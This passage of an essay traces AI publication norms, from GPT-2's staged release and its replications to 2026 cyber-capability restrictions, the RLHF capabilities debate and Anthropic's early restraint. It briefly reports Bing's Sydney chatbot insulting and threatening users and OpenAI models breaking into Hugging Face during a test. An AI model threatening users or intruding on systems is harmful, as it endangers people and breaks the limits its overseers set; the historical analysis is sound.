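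OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" was therefore a fair description of what amateurs had done in public. It was weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, whose activities OpenAI admitted it could not easily observe. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. There had also been little time to look for misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, which had been public for only 11 weeks when OpenAI released the full model.

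### The students who copied GPT-2

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a copy of the full-sized model. Any one of these groups could publish a copy whatever the others decided, which is the situation the unilateralist's curse describes.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, soon published their own replication of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, their article with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They argued that if they could do it, so could many others, and that OpenAI's delay therefore offered little protection. However, they did not have to start from scratch, because they adapted code from Grover, a similar model built by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

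They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so releasing one would help defenders. Grover's developers had found evidence for this, but OpenAI's November results partly contradicted it. A detector based on RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, consistently beat one based on a similarly sized version of GPT-2.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built his own version of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after discussing it with other researchers, according to Solaiman and colleagues. OpenAI was in contact with people who had built similar models and could try to persuade them not to publish, but it had no power to stop them. In an *Addendum* to his explanation, Leahy acknowledged that his model was weaker than OpenAI's, but he still thought that someone might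 use it as a shortcut to a better one and that releasing it would undermine his message in any case.

Leahy's decision is good evidence that an informal norm could influence someone outside the large laboratories. But it had little effect on who could obtain a full-sized model, because the Brown students published one anyway. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3.

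Some organisations followed OpenAI's example for a while. Grover's developers initially withheld their largest versions, and Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models. Salesforce published a language model along with an analysis of its possible effects on society.

### How much withholding delayed others

GPT-2 was a poor test of whether withholding works because it cost so little to copy. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and cost far more to train. OpenAI published a paper about it but not its weights, and let customers use it through an online service. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models to find out how the technology had spread by 2022.

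It took 23 months for another developer, Meta, to match GPT-3 and share the weights. Researchers could download its model, OPT-175B, if Meta approved their request. Cottier thought the main obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by a shortage of expertise. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million. By the time Meta trained its model, better hardware and methods had cut the cost to about $1.7 million.

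The lack of published training code mattered much less. His best guess was that it delayed EleutherAI's model by two months (90% confidence interval of one to six months) and Meta's by two weeks (interval of one to six weeks). The lack of suitable training data, and of code to prepare it, delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks. OpenAI had published many of GPT-3's technical settings, which saved EleutherAI the work of finding its own.

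OpenAI's closest rivals needed even less help. DeepMind had built a better model by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, though it did not publish the result for another year. According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind already had the money and the engineers, but until GPT-3 they had not realized that simply making language models larger would make them so useful. He guessed that without the relevant papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to reach that insight, with a range of one to 18 months.

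These findings suggest that withholding a model's weights does more against misuse than against competition, because a spammer needs a working model while a rich laboratory mainly needs to know that building one is worth the money. OpenAI had made the same choice with GPT-2, withholding the model but publishing the results and some impressive samples. This suited its stated concern about misuse, but anyone who feared that OpenAI was speeding up the race had more reason to worry about the paper than about the weights. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor speeding up the development of similar models, which strongly supports the community's old fear of hype.

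He also found that laboratories could gain time by delaying their papers. By his estimate, OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind held back a paper of its own for nine months. He thought both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but did not calculate by how much.

All these figures are rough. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted around 30 experts, but many of his estimates span a factor of ten, and he warned that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field. The contrast between the weights and the insight is more reliable than any particular number of weeks, because it depends mainly on who built these models and when.

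### Objections and replies

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He noted complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking media attention. He was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have released the model, but he set out a case for release because he thought that side had received little careful thought.

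OpenAI gained publicity, and it ended its explanation of the release strategy by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But a publicity stunt would hardly have needed nine months of studies with outside partners, or an admission that the decision might be wrong. OpenAI could have been sincere about the danger and also pleased with the attention.

A more lasting complaint is that OpenAI raised a false alarm. People came to remember GPT-2 as the model that was "too dangerous to release", which is much stronger than what OpenAI wrote. In 2026 a programmer still cited it online as an example of exaggerated claims about AI. Willison (2024) reported in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of its class for about $20, or 1/2,500 of the Brown students' estimate.

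Willison was commenting on an essay by Jack Clark, who had helped write the 2019 announcement and had since moved to Anthropic. Clark compared predicting AI's dangers to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone using imagined future risks to justify present policies, and he urged caution about giving governments powers they might never give back. He still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor AI's progress and effects more systematically.

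It is hard to show that the false alarm weakened later warnings. The public took warnings about AI seriously in 2023, when few people outside the field would have remembered GPT-2. The false alarm probably did more damage among programmers and researchers, who did remember it and whose support OpenAI needed to spread its publication norm.

Academic researchers had a more practical grievance. Gokaslan and Cohen could not tell whether they had filtered their training data as OpenAI had, because OpenAI had not published the details. They tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers, without success. OpenAI's partners had better access, but OpenAI had chosen them. The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) pointed out that auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide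 who should receive a model first. Such a board would have met much of the academic objection without requiring OpenAI to publish the weights sooner.

Some people defended OpenAI's decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that AI research could make sustainable progress only if researchers considered how their models might be misused. The best argument for OpenAI is that the staged release required little sacrifice. Other researchers waited nine months for a model with little commercial value, and in return the field got an example of how a lab could make agreements with partners, monitor misuse and publish its reasons.

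The staged release also gave researchers time to work on detection, though this was a smaller benefit. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each version of the model and setting it tested, so that outsiders could study GPT-2's output before they had the full model. They made some progress, but detection was still unreliable in November, and OpenAI expected it to get harder as models grew. A few more months would probably not have made it reliable.

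Staged release also requires a developer to keep the model secure until its full release. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report, described how this failed at Stability AI. The company first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman thought substantial research into a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

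### From GPT-2 to the cyber restrictions of 2026

OpenAI ended the GPT-2 experiment by publishing everything it had planned to, but then stopped doing so with its best language models. Cottier wrote that a laboratory might keep a model closed to stay ahead of competitors, protect intellectual property, avoid the attention of regulators, or reduce misuse and the bad publicity it brings. In 2022 he was 70% confident that the three leading developers would publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave both competition and safety as reasons for not describing the model's size or how it was built.

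Safety and commercial motives for withholding a model are hard to separate because they lead to the same policy. OpenAI gave up some control over GPT-2 at each stage of its release, even though the larger models would have been more valuable to it. A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to keep the weights secret whether or not they are dangerous. The closed models of the 2020s are therefore poor evidence that the 2019 norm succeeded.

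OpenAI later released new open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. Willison, writing on 5 August 2025, considered them "really good". Their Apache 2 licence lets people use and modify them freely, including commercially, but OpenAI kept its most capable models closed.

In 2026 laboratories went further and restricted who could use some capabilities. Anthropic, which had held back an early version of Claude in 2022, limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. It gave a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios, while the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

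Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei all put their names to the 2019 GPT-2 announcement before they helped to found Anthropic. The methods are also similar. In both cases the developer gave trusted partners early access and tried to learn about misuse before widening access. OpenAI's new statement of principles also echoes its 2018 charter. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* quotes the new statement as allowing for times when OpenAI must "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

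But the differences are large. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, by size, and intended to give everyone the same model in the end. In 2026 it gave different users different abilities and kept the weights, so it can withdraw access from a customer who misuses Astra. It could not have recalled GPT-2 after releasing it. The danger is also much better documented. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of what people might do with it, but by September 2026 OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face during a test.

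The 2026 restrictions may also owe more to cybersecurity than to GPT-2. Security researchers already had a custom of telling a software company about a flaw privately, so that it could fix the flaw before criminals learned of it. OpenAI borrowed from that custom in 2019 when it called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". A company with a model unusually good at finding such flaws would have had strong reasons to let defenders use it first, even if OpenAI had never withheld GPT-2.

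The rehearsal probably made the later restrictions easier to design and explain, because some of the people responsible had done something similar before. It is much less likely that the restrictions depended on it. They also share the main limitation of GPT-2's staged release, which is that they last only until someone else builds and releases an equivalent model. That took about six months for GPT-2 and almost two years for GPT-3.

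## Avoiding work that could advance AI capabilities

Staged release limited who could use a finished model. Some people in the AI safety community thought caution should start earlier, with the choice of what to research. Work done for safety can also make AI more capable or easier to sell, which may bring dangerous systems sooner. The community called this side effect a capabilities externality, and many members believed safety researchers should avoid work likely to have one, or keep the results private.

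MIRI and Conjecture, a London company, wrote down rules for avoiding work that could advance AI capabilities. Most people applied the norm informally, to themselves and each other, and they disagreed about what it covered. Two of the main disputes were over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that helped turn language models into chatbots, and interpretability, the study of models' internal workings.

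### How RLHF works and who developed it

A language model that has only learned to predict text may follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF trains it to give answers that people like. Developers typically do this in four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
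3. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. If two scores differ by *d*, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), which is 50% for no difference, 73% for a difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of 3.
4. The language model answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point, since it might otherwise find strange answers that score well but that nobody would want.

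A reward model makes it practical to train a language model on human judgments. People compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model can then score as many more as the training requires.

Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* notes that Paul Christiano, who had written about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, was the first author of the 2017 paper on it. His co-authors included Dario Amodei, who was then his manager, and DeepMind's Shane Legg. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of short video clips.

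Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year, and in 2018 he started a larger team to try the method on language models. The team finished its first project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready to use in products. Colleagues led by Ryan Lowe then used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, which OpenAI released in early 2022. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

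### Christiano's defence

Eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* why he still supported this research.

He started from what he considered the simplest plausible plan for aligning AI, in which people judge a system's actions and developers train it to do what people judge to be good. He expected this to run into trouble eventually, because people cannot reliably judge consequences they don't understand and a system might behave well until it could do something irreversible. He hoped that more elaborate methods would help, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But these methods also learn from expensive human judgements, which most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought was impractical. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would become interested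 in fixing its flaws.

Christiano then considered the downsides. He thought RLHF still made little difference to AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also made an argument about overhang, as Shah had. If models seem less capable than they are, he argued, investors spend less now and increase their spending more abruptly when they notice what the models can do. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he valued a slower pace later more than a delay now.

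He also estimated the harm from his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that it made him one of the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not one of the top ten. He thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is a little over three days.

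### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by the claim that RLHF mattered so little. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and had thereby advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and he recalled that Christiano had thought such a large effect was unlikely.

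Their estimates were closer than they first sounded. Habryka counted all AI spending in 2023, including spending inside large companies, and put the total at $200–500 billion. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised this total by 2–5%. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race. He also worried that more companies had joined the race.

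Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good examples of dialogue, so he would attribute almost none of the delay to RLHF. In his view, people were excited because ChatGPT was free and easy to use and they had not noticed how good language models had become.

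OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate answers people had rated highly and a later version with a reward model, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement in the later version. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The comparisons also measured average quality on ordinary tasks, whereas a company about to release a chatbot worries about the worst things the chatbot might write when users provoke it.

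In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users. One observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

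Later evidence is similarly mixed. In May 2023 researchers at Meta reported that they had fine-tuned a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. Evaluators judged its answers as good as or better than those of the later version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 65% of cases, but preferred GPT-4's answers in 57%. This supports Christiano's claim about the quality of answers to ordinary requests, which were most of what the researchers tested. OpenAI could probably have built an impressive chatbot without RLHF in 2022, but it might have been more reluctant to release it to millions of people.

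### Whether someone else would have done it

One critic of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work was at best neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research matters mainly because it makes something happen sooner or in a different way. He added that if his work did speed up AI, that was a downside to weigh against its benefits, as with most things people do.

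*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from Conjecture, warned that it is dangerous to argue that capabilities work does little harm if others will soon do the same work. It said that research is not an efficient market, because few people work at the cutting edge and they can overlook valuable ideas.

The history of RLHF gives this reply some support. Habryka pointed out that before ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind did publish a chatbot trained with human feedback in September 2022, but Irving helped lead that project. Christiano answered that the people who built ChatGPT would have tried RLHF or something equally good without him.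 They might have, but the technique seems to have spread largely through a small group of safety researchers, so it would probably have arrived later without them.

Christiano also said the most compelling argument against the value of his work was that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and used the time for work that suited smaller models. He had expected debate and related methods to produce interesting results with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about a factor of 100, and the methods seemed to start working only with later models.

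RLHF probably brought successful chatbots forward by more than Christiano first acknowledged, and it gave safety research less of a head start than he had hoped. If it sped up AI progress by a few weeks, a modest benefit would be enough to justify the work. But people who think ChatGPT changed the character of the AI race won't accept that the harm can be measured in weeks.

### Hendrycks and Woodside's test

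In 2022, before ChatGPT, the safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed a way to avoid such disputes. They suggested judging a method by its measured effects on both safety and general capabilities, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency, rather than by the researcher's intentions. Safety work should improve safety without improving those capabilities.

One of Hendrycks and Woodside's examples involved image classifiers. Models that are better at recognising ordinary pictures also tend to be better at noticing unusual ones, which is useful for safety. Researchers can therefore improve the detection of unusual pictures just by building a better classifier, but that only follows the usual trend. On the trend they plotted, even a perfect classifier would score about 88% on a detection measure where guessing scores 50%. To do better than that, researchers need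 methods aimed specifically at detection, which the test is meant to reward.

They applied the same reasoning to truthfulness, which they divided into three parts. They considered accuracy, or having correct beliefs about the world, a capability. The other two were safety goals: calibration, or expressing the right degree of confidence, and honesty, or reporting what one believes. They were suspicious of training models on human preferences, because people prefer smarter models. The commercial success of ChatGPT six months later fits this suspicion well.

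The test's result depends heavily on what researchers measure. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language benchmarks, so RLHF might have passed if researchers had looked only at those. RLHF would have failed Hendrycks and Woodside's version because their list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and following instructions.

They thought there might be more reason to accept advances in capabilities if safety research one day became impossible without them. But they saw no need to spend years improving AI to begin studying a safety problem, since researchers had plenty of others to work on.

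### Christiano's estimate of less than 1%

Christiano and Hendrycks argued about this in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. In the January 2023 interview, Altman described capabilities and alignment as "almost the same thing", because progress on each had helped the other. Christiano rejected this as a reason to go faster. He wrote that the important thing is how safe AI systems are at a given level of capability, and that reaching that level sooner doesn't make them safer. But he also thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that makes AI more useful.

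Hendrycks blamed InstructGPT for hastening ChatGPT's release and sending billions of dollars into AGI projects. He maintained that many safety topics, including interpretability and detecting hidden malicious behaviour in models, had no such side effects. Christiano disagreed, arguing that companies hesitate to use AI that is unreliable or confidently states falsehoods, so fixing these problems makes it more valuable. Hendrycks answered that making AI more valuable is different from making it generally more capable, and that the second matters far more.

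Christiano roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their work's side effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on computing power. He expected safety researchers to add less because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

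To see what this requires, suppose progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power. If 10% more researchers produce 3% more progress, the power is about 0.31. The table counts the safety researchers as an extra 10% and varies how much each advances capabilities compared with someone who does so full-time. The last column shows the result if extra researchers never got in each other's way and computing power didn't limit them.

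| Effect of one safety researcher on capabilities | Speed-up on Christiano's assumption | Speed-up with no crowding |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of a capabilities researcher's | 0.3% | 1% |
| One third | 1% | 3.3% |
| Equal | 3% | 10% |
| Three times | 8.5% | 30% |

So Christiano's figure holds if the average safety researcher advances capabilities less than a third as much as a capabilities researcher. This assumption matters most because a safety researcher's effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to several times that of a capabilities researcher, while removing the crowding effect roughly triples the answer.

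Less than a third seems plausible for a typical researcher, but a few exceptional people can change the average. One commenter replied that safety researchers seemed unusually good at having ideas that matter for AGI, and named Christiano's own work on human feedback as a prime example. Another argued that helping to create AI laboratories should count as capabilities work. The safety community would then have done a large share of the last decade's capabilities work, because OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible for so much of it.

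Christiano thought safety-minded people had accelerated AI mainly by helping OpenAI train GPT-3, which showed the field how much it could gain just by making models larger. He did not count this as an accidental effect of safety research, because the people involved had meant GPT-3 to be a big advance. That distinction is sensible for someone choosing a research topic, but it means his estimate leaves out what may have been the community's largest contribution to faster AI.

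If the estimate is right, ignoring externalities does little harm. A 1% speed-up over ten years brings the end of the period forward by about five weeks, and a tenth of the field can work on safety without this restriction. Christiano wrote that he would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities progress than one unit of safety and none of capabilities. He is right unless one unit of capabilities progress does at least as much harm as nine units of safety progress do good.

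Hendrycks's best reply was that researchers who want to publish, and employers who want better products, can easily persuade themselves that a project is worth its side effects. He therefore thought a fairly strict rule would produce better decisions than asking everyone to weigh harms and benefits, even if weighing them is the right standard in principle. Christiano thought the safety community made the opposite mistake of overestimating how much its research mattered to the rest of AI.

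### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability tools that reveal what a model is computing should help researchers notice when it is dangerous, but they can also help engineers find and fix its weaknesses. Many people hoped interpretability would be an exception to the concern about advancing capabilities, because understanding a model doesn't obviously make it better at anything.

Conjecture, founded in 2022, took this possibility seriously from the start. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, had once decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, and its early research included interpretability. In July 2022 it published an internal policy with three levels of disclosure. Staff could share secret information only with specific individuals, private information only with a fixed group, and public information with anyone. Like MIRI's practice, the policy restricted discussion between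 colleagues as well as publication. Conjecture later said it worried less about accidental side effects of safety research than about people who deliberately advanced capabilities and justified it as useful for alignment.

In April 2023 Soares wrote that he still supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He wanted researchers to stop publishing if they came to understand AI well enough to advance the frontier significantly. Later that month the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that no general rule would work. They recommended showing the riskier results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

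Hendrycks challenged people who thought interpretability was risky to name one major advance that it had decisively influenced. They pointed to H3 (December 2022) and Hyena (early 2023), two designs meant to replace most or all of a transformer's attention mechanism. Attention compares every word in a text with every other word, so the computation it requires roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length.

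The link to interpretability came through "induction heads", parts of a transformer that Anthropic researchers had described in 2022. When a word reappears, an induction head looks up what followed it before and predicts the same again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", for example, it helps the model complete the next "Mrs". H3's developers built simple tests of this ability, found that existing alternatives to attention did poorly on them, and designed H3 to do better. Hyena's developers used similar tests. They reported that small Hyena models matched transformers with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and that Hyena's replacement for attention ran 100 times faster than attention on texts of about 64,000 tokens.

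So interpretability did inform new architectures, but its share of the gains is unclear. The 20% figure is for Hyena's whole design, and interpretability contributed only some of the tests that guided that design. AI researchers had also been using similar memory tests since at least 2014, so they might have found the same weakness without knowing about induction heads. In December 2023, the developers of Mamba, another alternative to attention, also tested it on an induction task. But the best-known language models still rely on attention, at least in part. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much interpretability has sped up AI progress.

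Researchers mostly kept publishing. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released large studies of the concepts that their models represent internally. The published work has not produced an obvious leap in capabilities, and outside safety researchers have used it heavily. The fear that such research would advance capabilities may still have been justified, because a laboratory that found something commercially valuable could have kept it to itself.

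Testing models for dangerous abilities can also have side effects. In 2023 a commenter suggested that the developers of AutoGPT might have got the idea from OpenAI's account of safety tests by a group called ARC Evals. AutoGPT was a program that had GPT-4 pursue goals on its own. The commenter thought the tests had sped up its development by a few weeks at most, since many other people were building similar programs.

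### Soares's request to stop

In 2023 Soares also published a short appeal, which he had drafted before that March's pause letter. He called it "highly anti-social" to push the frontier of AI capabilities and asked people who were doing so directly and deliberately to stop. He still thought humanity should build AGI eventually, once people understood what they were doing. He exempted alignment researchers whose work sometimes advanced capabilities as a side effect they regretted, though he thought some of them made the trade-off badly.

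A reader objected that this exemption made the request pointless, because anyone likely to see the request would believe the exemption covered them. The objection may be unfair, since plenty of people in AI regard faster progress as a benefit and don't claim to regret it, but those people had the least reason to do what Soares asked.

Readers also struggled to apply the norm. One, who could not find a job in AI safety, asked whether it ruled out designing web pages for OpenAI, building infrastructure for a smaller company, or working at Google on something other than AI. Someone answered that it was fine to build products with existing models but not to do even routine work for a company advancing the frontier. Another reader proposed that safety organisations hire as many people as they could to keep them out of capabilities work. A third pointed out that this would reward people for threatening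 to do capabilities work.

### The ideas people gave up

By this time some members of the community thought the norm was doing more harm than good. One critic on LessWrong described someone advising a would-be doctoral student in machine learning to choose an unimportant topic, to avoid bringing AGI closer. The critic argued that such advice kept people who cared about AI risk from becoming respected researchers, investors or senior employees, and that alignment researchers made slower progress because they didn't share their ideas. In the critic's view, people should stop worrying about speeding up AI and ask only how to make it safer.

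The critic also offered a psychological explanation, that people fear making things worse more than they enjoy making them better. On this account, they believe a vague story about how a paper might accelerate AI but doubt an equally vague story about how its author might make safety more respectable.

A respondent agreed that the drawbacks were real but thought it absurd to ignore timing altogether, because some projects bring AGI much closer for almost no benefit. The respondent considered it safe to hold back an idea that nobody can build AGI without discovering, because someone else will eventually publish it and a safety researcher can then build on it openly. The respondent decided case by case, found this "super annoying and stressful", and never learned which decisions had been right.

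Holding back an idea, like waiting in general, can leave too little time to develop it. If a researcher holds back an idea for a safety method that takes ten years to develop, and someone else publishes the idea two years before AGI, the method will not be ready in time. Holding back works better for ideas that need little further development.

Nobody knows how many useful ideas people abandoned, since people rarely announce that they have dropped an idea. The best evidence that this happened is Soares's 2018 account of MIRI researchers flinching away from new ideas. But MIRI was unusually cautious, and most of the field worked on ordinary machine-learning systems and published freely.

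### Refusing jobs, and the reaction to Mechanize

Some people extended the norm to refusing any job at a leading AI company. The usual argument against refusing is that the companies will exist anyway, with fewer employees who care about safety. One defender of the companies claimed that their safety work would be worth having even if they had brought superintelligence one to five years closer. Others were just as sure that the world would be better off if OpenAI had never existed. People who took such jobs hoping to influence their employer also risked gradually adopting its views, and they could look hypocritical if they called for a halt to AI development outside work. Refusing these jobs never became general practice, since the companies employed some of the largest safety teams.

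A dispute in 2025 partly shows how much of the norm remained. That April, three former employees of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends and has funding from safety-minded donors, launched a start-up called Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces where developers could train AI agents, and eventually to automate all work. So Mechanize was deliberately advancing capabilities, which Soares had asked people not to do and which Christiano's defence of safety research did not cover.

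One of the founders later complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor". He thought that the case for slowing AI rested on questionable assumptions and that many effective altruists treated it as part of their identity. Another member replied that the accusation was unreasonable, that the accuser did not speak for the movement, and that the founders did not seem to have benefited unduly from Epoch's donors. By 2025, someone who left a safety-funded organisation to advance capabilities could still expect public condemnation that other members of the community would call unfair.

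## Anthropic's early restraint in advancing and releasing models

Anthropic has drawn accusations like those against Mechanize, on a much larger scale. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, founded the company in 2021. In *Anthropic AI*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak quotes a Financial Times report that the split followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after it took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Many people in the AI safety community supported the new company. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested early, and 80,000 Hours recommended it to engineers.

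For about two years, Anthropic seemed to justify the support it had received. It kept most of its capabilities research to itself and released its first chatbot only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2026 its models were among the most capable in the world, and it had withdrawn a promise to stop training them if its safeguards fell behind.

### Why a safety company would build frontier models

*Core views on AI safety*, an essay Anthropic published on 8 March 2023, sets out the company's case. In 2019, several of Anthropic's founders had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computation and data. They then led the training of GPT-3. Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 took about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2, and that the computation used for the largest models might grow another 1,000-fold within five years. It put the chance of broadly human-level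 AI within a decade at more than 10%.

Anthropic argued that if such systems were coming, safety researchers needed to study large models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and methods such as debate worked only on large models. Researchers also needed to see how safety methods changed as models grew. If large models were very dangerous, only experiments on them were likely to prove it. Paying for access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers also needed to retrain a model and examine its internal workings.

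Paul Christiano's difficulties with debate support part of this, though Hendrycks and Woodside thought researchers had plenty to study without first improving AI.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. But it thought excessive caution would confine the most careful researchers to systems "far behind the frontier". This is a good argument for working near the frontier, but it doesn't require Anthropic to have the best model, because a lab a few months behind the leader could study nearly all the same problems.

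Anthropic's plan for using its findings depended on how hard safety proved to be. If the problem was difficult but solvable, it would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods. If nobody could make advanced AI safe, it would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building it. It warned that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed. The evidence for stopping might therefore come when Anthropic had the most to lose by stopping.

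Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because, as he wrote in his notes on it, *Anthropic*, the company had not discussed anyone's incentives. He thought its founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to go faster, and that a claim that they would resist needed much more justification.

### The Claude that Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic generally did not publish capabilities research, such as ways of making language models more efficient, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It considered RLHF safety research, but accepted that it also had commercial value.

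Anthropic also tried to be careful about demonstrating powerful models, even when it didn't explain how they worked. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. By March 2023 it had begun offering Claude to outsiders, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's early restraint was better suited to slowing a race than OpenAI's had been with GPT-2, because Anthropic avoided demonstrating what its model could do. OpenAI had published impressive samples, the kind of publicity that encourages rivals.

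OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six to nine months after Anthropic had trained Claude. Had Anthropic released Claude that summer, it might have started the chatbot boom a few months earlier. Christiano's and Habryka's guesses of how much ChatGPT hastened powerful AI ranged from one to 16 weeks. Starting the boom a few months earlier would probably have had a smaller effect than the boom itself, so on these guesses, Anthropic's decision not to release Claude delayed powerful AI by roughly a few days to three months.

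Anthropic also gained some months to study a strong model before it had customers to serve. But it let OpenAI introduce the public to chatbots and set other companies' expectations of how quickly to release them. If a more cautious company had gone first, it might have set a better example, or it might have started the same race and led it.

Some people wanted Anthropic to wait longer before releasing Claude. An anonymous forum post, *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, made this request. One reader replied that Anthropic's staff were probably already weighing such concerns. The poster came to dislike the post and deleted most of its text. Another reader wanted someone to write a more detailed version, because newcomers to AI safety tended to trust Anthropic for its connection with effective altruism.

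### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

Anthropic's main public statements from these years contain no promise to stay behind the frontier. Matuschak records that when the company announced raising $124 million in May 2021, it said it wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. The March 2023 essay comes closest to a promise. Anthropic did not write that it was unwilling to speed up AI by releasing the world's best model, but a reader could reasonably infer this from its unwillingness to do so by publishing papers.

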